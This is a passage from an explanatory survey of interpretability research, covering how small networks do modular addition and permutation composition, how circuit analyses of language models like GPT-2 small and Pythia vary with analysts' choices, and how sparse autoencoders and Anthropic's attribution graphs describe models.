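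The omission is harmless for someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network needs as the modulus grows. But the pizza algorithm can explain why a network with one circle left gets certain distances wrong, and the template cannot. An experimenter can measure the difference between clocks and pizzas, so they are distinct procedures, whereas many physicists take the three methods for the spring to be just different descriptions of one procedure.

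The template may be too loose. The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on its length, so the whole set of numbers qualifies. A plain wave is positive on about half its circle, so one neuron may narrow the answer only to about half the numbers, whereas under the exact theorem it narrowed the answer to a third or a quarter of them. Most of the template's content seems to be the claim that neurons follow simple waves on a small number of circles.

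Even that claim has exceptions. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (a table that turns each number into a list of activations) learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, or 29 for arithmetic modulo 59. McCracken's group found that adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why. In deeper transformers, some later neurons also need more complicated waves.

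### Combining permutations

Addition modulo 12 is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. Combining three elements must give the same result whichever neighbouring pair is combined first. One element must leave every other unchanged, as adding 0 does, and each element must have an element that undoes it.

Shuffles also form a group. Three books in the order A, B, C can be shuffled in six ways, including leaving them in place. Swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B, so order matters, unlike in addition. Mathematicians call the group of shuffles of five objects S5. It has 120 elements and 14,400 ordered pairs, and researchers have trained networks to take any of these pairs and output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the two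 in order.

Cosets divide the shuffles into sets, as remainders divide the whole numbers. With three books, the shuffles form three cosets of two shuffles each, which leave the first book where it is, move it to second place or move it to third. Grouping the shuffles by which book they bring to a given place produces another family of cosets.

We can also study a group through its representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. If the corners of an equilateral triangle stand for the places of three books, each shuffle corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a two-by-two matrix can describe. A representation that cannot be split into smaller ones is called irreducible.

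In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) claimed that networks multiply such matrices. On their account, the network looks up the matrix for each input and multiplies the two. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, a total called the trace. The trace is largest for a correct candidate, because the final product then leaves everything where it was. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, by 60° for 2 and 120° for 4.

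Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network seemed to fit this account. Traces from just two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its 120 scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation reduced the network's error on unseen pairs by 70%. They also reported extracting the product matrices from the hidden neurons.

### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same architecture on the same task and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1. Nearly every neuron responded to cosets.

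With three books, such a neuron could check whether the two shuffles together move the first book to third place. The first shuffle contributes 1, 0 or −1 if it puts that book in place 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The second contributes −1, 0 or 1 if the book it moves to third place comes from place 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The contributions cancel if the first shuffle puts the book in the place from which the second moves a book to third. The neuron fires only if the total is positive, in which case the first book cannot have ended up in third place. By combining many such clues, the network can rule out every answer but one.

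This would be hard to distinguish from matrix multiplication using only the scores. Suppose a network with three books scores each candidate by how many books that candidate puts in the right place.

| Candidate | Books in the right place | Trace for the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| The correct shuffle | 3 | 2 |
| The three that differ from it by one swap | 1 | 0 |
| The two that differ from it by a rotation | 0 | −1 |

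The trace is always one less than the number of books in the right place, so both methods would select the same answer by the same margin. Stander and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind and conclude that the match between the scores and the traces does not show that a network multiplies matrices.

They also had evidence from inside the networks, where many neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. In 126 of their 128 S5 networks, removing the neurons without this pattern left the accuracy unchanged. When they then replaced the function each neuron applies with an absolute value, the error fell, although most changes of this sort would damage a network. They would expect this result if the neurons served to distinguish zero from everything else, and they argue that the matrix account doesn't predict it.

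The two groups disagreed about the facts, since one reported finding product matrices in the hidden neurons and the other could not find them.

### The structure both groups missed

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied the same kind of network and confirmed that each neuron draws on a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai's group had observed, and responds to cosets, as Stander's group had observed. But neither observation explains how the neurons work together.

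In the example with three books, the neuron used the values 1, 0 and −1 for the places. On Stander's account, another neuron could use different values. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks all the neurons in a circuit share one set of values, and that there is a neuron for every combination of starting and final place, which makes nine neurons for three books and 25 for five.

They describe this geometrically. The places correspond to the corners of the triangle or, for five books, to five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The matrices only rearrange these points, and each value measures how far a point lies along one fixed direction. So a neuron's response depends on a representation's matrices, but only through where they send a point, which is why it also depends on cosets.

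When a neuron fires, it lowers the score of every candidate that would make the move that neuron checks for, and raises the scores of the others. For three books, adding up the contributions of the nine neurons gives the correct answer a score of 2 and every wrong answer at most 0.5. These figures are the same for all 36 pairs of shuffles, because the shared values make the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer.

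This account also explains why networks trained on S5 learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, as Chughtai's group had noticed. According to the account, a minimal circuit needs 25 neurons for the first representation and 100 for the second.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proof, a method that Jason Gross and others had developed. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee how accurate it is without running it on every input.

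Researchers wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The program calculates the right answer's lead over the next highest score in the idealised network, then a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. With three books, the ideal lead is 1.5, so if every real score is less than 0.75 from its ideal value, the right answer must still come first. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the program can show that the right answer comes first. A false explanation might make this guarantee uselessly low, but never higher than the true accuracy.

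The idealised network has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so the program needs to run it only once. For networks trained on S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to test all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks.

The proof isn't needed in practice, because it saves only a second and a half over a brute-force test, which gives the exact accuracy. The comparison is useful as a measure of the explanation, since a vague explanation would leave the program with too many possibilities to rule out. The coset account led to a guarantee of 0% for every network, because it does not specify the neurons' values or their effects on the scores closely enough and the program had to assume the worst case. The matrix account treats the step in which the neurons multiply as a black box, and Wu's group could not get a useful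 guarantee from it either.

The 0% result is only weak evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof required choices, and that some of their assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. In their view, a strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is not strong evidence against it.

They think experiments on a network's internal activity have the opposite weakness. They repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Stander's group had said that their confidence came from these experiments. Passing a causal test is therefore weaker evidence if a network that works differently would also pass it, though failing one can still be informative.

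A strong guarantee doesn't establish identifiability, because another explanation might lead to a different idealised network that is also close to the real one. The guarantee also wouldn't distinguish between two descriptions of the same idealised network, such as one in terms of books and places and one in terms of matrices and directions.

### The networks without a strong guarantee

Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 of the 100 networks fitted their explanation and 45 did not. Coincidentally, 45 networks also had a guarantee of at least 95%, but these were different networks. The reported averages imply that the networks that didn't fit had almost no guaranteed accuracy, so the 45 with strong guarantees must all be among the 55 that fitted. The other ten that fitted had weaker guarantees, perhaps because the proof was too loose even though the explanation was right.

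The other 45 networks also answered essentially every pair correctly. In some, the neurons did not share one set of values. These networks had larger weights and larger, though still tiny, errors than the others, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some combinations of places had no neuron. Wu's group speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, as other researchers had suggested for modular addition.

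All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier groups had found in single neurons. Wu's account is therefore more complete than either earlier one but covers fewer networks. Someone who had looked only for those properties could have concluded that all the networks worked the same way. The failed proofs led the researchers to examine the exceptions.

This also affects the broader conjecture by McCracken and colleagues that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate coset circuits. They have evidence for modular addition and rely on Stander's results for permutations. The conjecture may be correct, but Wu's evidence suggests that finding cosets in a network would only partly explain how it gets the right answer.

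### Why training produces representations

These studies examined networks after training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how the patterns arise during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation with probability one. Chughtai's group had observed neurons with single representations. In modular addition, this means that each neuron settles on one frequency.

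They also prove that each neuron uses its representation in an especially simple way after training. A neuron that uses a four-by-four matrix could give each of the 16 entries a separate weight, but two lists of four numbers are enough to generate all 16 weights. The output weights are also proportional to a product of the weights from the two input layers. The formula Wu and colleagues found for a single neuron has exactly this form.

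For groups in which order makes no difference, such as modular addition, He and colleagues can also describe the network as a whole. Each neuron starts training with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one that is dominant at the start almost always stays dominant. With enough neurons, each frequency dominates in roughly the same number of them, and the network reaches its answer by something like a majority vote. This description fits the single-layer networks that learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, but not the transformers that use only a few.

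The theory predicts that if such a network adds 2 and 4 modulo 59, the highest score will go to 6, but 4 and 8, which are twice the inputs, will stand out half as much. This happens because the neurons in the theory square their totals. The square of x + y contains 2xy, which supplies the multiplication the clock algorithm needs, but also x² and y², which produce the two extra peaks.

The networks in the dispute over permutations replaced negative totals with zero instead of squaring the totals, and they were trained on only some of the pairs. Researchers in He's group assume that the network sees every pair, so their theory doesn't explain how a network gets unseen pairs right. They also simplify the training process by assuming that all the scores stay close to zero. They prove that this simplification stays accurate for a limited time, but their theorem describes where the simplified process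 ends up if it runs for ever.

The main theorem also treats each neuron separately. It doesn't show that the neurons will respond to cosets or explain why they come to share one set of values in some of Wu's networks but not in others.

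## Language-model circuits: whether analysts find the same mechanism

A language model does many different things, unlike a network trained only to add modulo 113, so an analyst has to choose one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. Several studies have measured how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, including the test, the prompts and the search settings.

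### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. OpenAI released the model in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

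As in the example of Juana and Kristi, one can solve the task by finding the repeated name and giving the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads do something similar. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to steer a third group, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

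The model gives every candidate word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. On average, the right name scores 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. When the researchers replaced the activity of all the heads outside the circuit with averages, the difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the original. They left the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers intact. The model can't do the task without those layers, so part of the mechanism remained unexplained.

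The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model selects the name that occurs only once, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John did not cause a similar increase. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

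### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they knocked out all three name movers, but the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they added eight of these to the circuit as "backup name movers". Half of the eight behave much like name movers even when nothing is knocked out, while the others normally do something different.

As with two neurons that carry the same value, ablation alone would make the name movers look unimportant. Some of the backup heads also change their behaviour in response to the ablation, so the experiment reveals a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. But Thomas McGrath and others later found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout, which they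 called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, both should get worse by similar amounts. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the results differ, they found some whose removal left the circuit's lead and the model's lead up to 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the model's original lead.

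The faithfulness score did not reveal this. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's lead, even though its incompleteness was easier to show than the larger circuit's. The smaller circuit also left out two heads that work against the right answer, so the effects of its omissions may have partly cancelled out, as the two errors in the ideal gas law do for hot carbon dioxide.

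### How the test affects the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares how researchers test circuits. It lists six choices, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which words. Each of the seven earlier studies it surveys used a different combination. In the paper's experiments, seemingly insignificant changes in method often altered the faithfulness score substantially.

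Analysts who ablate part of a model must choose what to replace its activations with. Wang and colleagues used average activations from sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. These averages don't indicate which name is right, but they preserve the grammar, including the expectation that a name comes next. The circuit therefore only has to explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". If the researchers had used zeros, the circuit would also have had to explain why the model predicts a name at all. Craver and Kaplan recommend stating what needs explaining as a contrast, and here the ablation sets that contrast even if nobody has stated it.

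Analysts must also choose whether to test components or the connections between them, called edges. Suppose heads P, Q and R all belong to a circuit, and an analyst claims that P sends information to Q but not to R. A test that keeps whole heads leaves P's output intact, so R still receives it, and the test can succeed with help from a connection the analyst left out. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang's group described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads.

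Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict tests for a circuit:

- On a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the full model as the model is to outscore the circuit.
- After the circuit has been removed, the rest of the model should have scores that are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
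- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers have added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, another passed one, and the other two, including the indirect-object circuit, failed all three.

The first test is very demanding because it counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, even slightly. A circuit with 87% of the model's lead would probably do worse on most prompts even if it always chose the same name. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits were far from random parts of their models. The failures therefore suggest that the 2022 circuit is incomplete, as Wang's group had already found, and that some of its connections are unnecessary. Wang's group had checked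 only whether whole heads were necessary, and each one made at least a small difference.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Wang's group worked out their circuit by hand, but researchers now often use automatic methods. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a preprint from June 2026, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used one of these methods to test whether a circuit depends on which words appear in the prompts. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). The task was to continue a repeated sequence. Given "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, the model should produce "D".

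The researchers divided words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition in which words appeared as often as they do in ordinary text. For each condition they drew three sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The automatic method, ACDC, goes through a model's connections one by one. It replaces each connection's signal with the one from a prompt without the repetition, and discards the connection if the model's output barely changes. In the largest model, ACDC kept about 3% of the connections.

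The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 55, their overlap is 55/145, or 38%. The average overlaps in the largest model were similar, at 38.5% for circuits from the same band and 36.6% for circuits from different bands. So the choice of words made a small difference, but drawing new prompts from the same band changed over 40% of a circuit's connections.

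These differences had little effect on the circuits' performance. In the largest model, circuits were right 88% of the time on their own band and 86% on the others. The researchers also added the connections that ACDC had found in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the connections' own band and by 73 on the others. They call this pattern "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised for certain words but don't behave that way.

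The largest model is an exception that the averages don't show. Its circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92% of the time on common words, but its circuits from the two more common bands were right only 72% of the time on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits contain more connections. That may be correct, but the circuits still aren't fully interchangeable. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, circuits again transferred well, but in most models the imbalance was reversed.

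The study also shows that testing connections and testing components can give very different results. The core shared by all five conditions is a set of connections. In an edge-level test, which keeps only those connections, the core of the largest model gets about 12% of answers right. In a source-level test, which keeps everything sent out by any component in the core, it gets about 97%. The gap of 85 percentage points comes entirely from connections that ACDC did not select for the core. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. Someone who used only the source-level test would think the core was a nearly complete explanation.

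### What transfer shows about mechanisms

Good transfer would mean little if circuits with different mechanisms also passed the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case in which they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The first rule was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the second was to ignore the earlier words and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components.

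The researchers' method detected the difference in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly, whereas the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

However, the two rules also require different answers. A circuit that copies will give the wrong answer when the model is supposed to use the table, no matter how its parts work. The control therefore shows that the method can distinguish circuits that compute different things, but not that it can distinguish different ways of computing the same thing. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, both add correctly modulo 59, so a test that checks only whether answers are correct could not tell them apart.

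Two other findings support the idea of a single copying mechanism. The shared core contains 85–100% of the well-known copying mechanism, in which some heads record which word came before each word and others use this record to find what followed the current word last time. The researchers also transplanted activations from a run on one band into a run on another, and the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the transplants worked best in later layers, where the model may already have found it.

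The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one family of models, and that ACDC kept or discarded each connection for all positions in the prompt at once. Circuits that used the same connections at different positions would therefore have looked the same.

### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, preprint, August 2026) again studies GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, but varies the analysis instead of the words. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents describing the system's general logic. Such a document would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same system, would have filed an incompatible one.

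Mahale identified seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to search for the circuit, what to replace activations with and how to score the result. He took every option from published software and planned to run all the combinations. One search option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the required score in 8,279 of them. A fixed program turned the circuit from each of the other 7,561 into a short claim about which layers dominate and how widely the behaviour is spread.

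Two randomly chosen analyses supported different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, supported by 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is widely distributed. The second most common, supported by 28.5%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers.

Mahale says these claims contradict each other. They do if each is about which layers matter most, but both could come from analyses of the same mechanism. In Wang's account, the model has to detect the repeated name before later heads can copy the other name. An analysis that keeps only the last steps will emphasise late layers, and one that keeps a large part of the model may emphasise early layers. The analysts would then disagree about how to summarise the mechanism, even if they agreed on its steps.

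Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file. An official sets a tolerance, α, and the claim is "filable" if at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses agree with it. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% would have to agree, so a share of 41.1% falls far short. Even when the claims were so coarse that there were only two, the more common one reached 72.9%.

The rule is useful in practice because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But the rule measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something uninformative. In Mahale's simulations, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always produced the same claim, because they touched every component in the model. At those sizes, a claim based on random connections would pass the test at any tolerance.

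### The effect of circuit size

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, or nearly a third of the model. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs with different claims fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. It was 27.1% when he also removed size from the wording of the claims. Both figures are still above the 20% threshold he had set before running the study.

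The 27.5% average combines two very different groups. The circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to the same claim. Mahale's figures imply that two smaller circuits of equal size still led to different claims about 45% of the time. An analyst would have the most hope of understanding these smaller circuits, so the average may understate the problem.

At equal sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and random circuits in 42.3%, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model. Over the whole study, the discovered circuits gave less consistent claims than random circuits of the same sizes, which disagreed in 67.7% of pairs. This happened because large random circuits always agree.

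The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but differences in size must partly explain this. A circuit of 10 connections that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would have an overlap of just 0.1% with it, even though the two did not conflict. The low median is therefore weaker evidence of rival explanations than it seems.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale argues that his results rebut the claim that different circuits share one mechanism. He reasons that circuits with the same mechanism should get the same examples right and wrong. His circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but given their accuracy, they would have agreed on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

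| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word from earlier in the prompt | Choosing between two names |
| What varied | How common the words were, and the sample of prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Search method | Mainly ACDC, with one threshold per model | Six methods based on estimated effects |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% on average in the four larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |
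| Overlap | 37–76% on average between bands | Median of 4% |

The studies differ in nearly every respect, so both sets of results could be correct. Changing the words may alter the circuit a given search method finds without much effect on its performance, while changing the method may produce circuits that perform quite differently. Bayat Makou's group found some evidence for this when they tried a method related to Mahale's. In the four larger models, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

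Mahale's kappa is also weak evidence about mechanisms. A third of his circuits had only 10 connections, and accuracy at the low end was 51%. If "correct" means preferring the right one of two names, as it usually does for this task, those circuits performed at about chance level. Two such circuits will agree only by chance, and neither explains how the model succeeds. Mahale also doesn't state whether he compared each pair of circuits on the same prompts. His random seeds determined which prompts an analysis used, and a comparison across different prompts would give a kappa near zero whatever the circuits were doing.

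The better circuits in his study were up to 95% accurate, but their kappa was still below 0.05. However, circuits this accurate make few mistakes to compare, and two that share a mechanism could make different mistakes because they lack different minor connections. Bayat Makou's circuits might have no higher kappa. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but given their average accuracies, they would agree on roughly 79–92% even if their mistakes were unrelated.

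The two studies don't clearly conflict over whether circuits are interchangeable, because neither study's measurements establish whether the other's circuits are. A fairer test would take only the circuits from Mahale's study that do the task well, run them on the same prompts and compare what their components do. Mahale has planned a smaller version of his study on Pythia-160m, one of the models Bayat Makou's group used, but he had not run it when he published, so his published results cover one model and one task.

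### Scar, Simba and twelve neurons

Both studies looked at connections between large components, but a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire concerned individual neurons. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills Simba's father. When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether other neurons could replace them.

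A 2026 preprint by Ömer Yavuz, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined similar questions in three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as his father's killer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, in this case who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

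Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For many of the other questions, one or two neurons were enough. The groups had much less effect on questions about other subjects.

In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons changed the answer, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that were each enough to change it. Such subsets can arise without two rival mechanisms if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 2.2, and patching any one of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. Any five neurons are then enough, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 3.2, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven must share at least two.

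The measured effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets were indeed more common when the model was less confident. They occurred in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a higher lead. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. Still, many of these subsets are probably parts of one sum. Disturbing either subset is enough to change the answer, whereas in GPT-2, backup heads took over when researchers removed one set, so the model kept working.

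A separate experiment with capital cities shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. Yavuz gave a model with 600 million parameters a choice between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, and found 12 neurons that mattered to its answers. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions.

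Setting these neurons to zero had removed a constant signal that the later layers rely on. When Yavuz instead replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, so they could not have determined the model's choice of city. An analyst who had only set them to zero might have concluded that they store knowledge about capitals.

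The study is small, with at most 11 multi-step questions per model and one random group for each. Yavuz also did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with activations from riddles about other films would help show whether the neurons together carry anything specific to *The Lion King*.

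## Learned features and replacement models: idealised descriptions of large networks

In an image classifier called Inception v1, one neuron responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons like this are awkward to use in an explanation because their activity alone doesn't show what the network has detected. Researchers therefore often describe a large network in terms of other units, which they find by training a second network on its activations. These units are usually easier to interpret, but they reproduce the original network only approximately, and training the second network again can produce different units.

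### Why one neuron responds to several things

Suppose a layer has four neurons and must represent six properties of a picture. Four neurons make six pairs, so the network could use one pair for each property. Neurons 1 and 2 might be active together for a cat's face, and neurons 1 and 3 for the front of a car. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three properties, even if they are unrelated. The code works as long as only one property is present. If all four neurons are active, the picture could contain the properties for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4.

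This is superposition on a small scale. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as sparse, meaning that far fewer features are active at any one time than there are neurons. Sparsity is plausible for language, since few sentences mention both football and tax law.

### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features plus an error. It chooses the features from a dictionary that is usually much larger than the number of neurons. "Feature" here means a piece of internal activity, not a property of the input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the usual equations. If h is the list of activations,

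z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation gives z, the activity of every feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of these values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder computes the reconstruction, ĥ, by multiplying each direction by its feature's activity, summing the results and adding a constant. The error is h − ĥ.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

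‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

This is the squared error plus a penalty for using features, weighted by α. A common penalty is the sum of the features' activities. Some versions have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the most active features.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the effect of the penalty. Let (1, 0) be the direction for red and (0, 1) for blue, so that a purple such as (1, 1) is a mixture. The dictionary may also contain a separate purple feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71). With α at 0.5, the losses are as follows.

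| Activations | Features used | Squared error | Sum of activities | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | Red 1, blue 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| (1, 0.2) | Red 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.54 |
| (1, 1) | Red 1, blue 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | Purple 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

For (1, 0.2), leaving out the small amount of blue gives a lower training loss, despite a small reconstruction error. For (1, 1), using the purple feature gives a lower loss than using red and blue together, although the reconstruction is perfect either way. So if purple is common in the data, training favours a purple feature, whether or not the original network ever processes purple differently from red plus blue.

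### Anthropic's replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes activations but not how a network gets from one layer's activations to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tried to describe this computation too. They studied a small 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They kept the attention layers and trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to replace the ordinary neurons between them. A transcoder is trained to approximate the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

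Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million, 235 and 21.7%.

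These errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore measure the error at each layer and add it back as a constant. They also fix how strongly each attention head attends to each position at the values from the original model's run. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

The researchers built this match in, so it is no evidence that the two models work alike. Similarly, for the mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K, subtracting 2.5 bar from the ideal gas law's prediction makes it agree with van der Waals's equation. But in two litres the same correction gives 10.0 bar, and van der Waals's equation gives 11.8. To learn whether the local replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original, researchers have to change something in both and compare the effects.

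### Attribution graphs

Researchers draw the local replacement model's computation on a prompt as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. The strength of the arrow between two features is the earlier feature's activity times the weight connecting them. For example, a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the later feature's input. Because the researchers hold the attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its total input.

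In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the words' initials, and these feed other features that promote "DAG". The researchers tested this by reversing the sign of some features' activity in the original model. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA".

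When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in its graph computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the answer. Together they give 95. Reversing the features for the 6 made the model answer 98, which has the same tens digit as 95 and the same last digit as 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into this pattern, because reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would end in 2.

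### What the graphs omit or misstate

The most obvious gap is the errors, which appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace where they came from. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Errors mattered less in a more typical graph, where features accounted for 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's importance, and 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt entirely through features.

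Fixing the attention has a larger drawback. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because some attention heads attend to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but omits how the heads came to attend to it. This omission is an abstraction when the graph describes one run. It becomes an idealisation when researchers use the graph to predict the effect of changing a feature, because the change could also alter the attention. The researchers also fixed the attention in their experiments, so those tests could not detect such effects.

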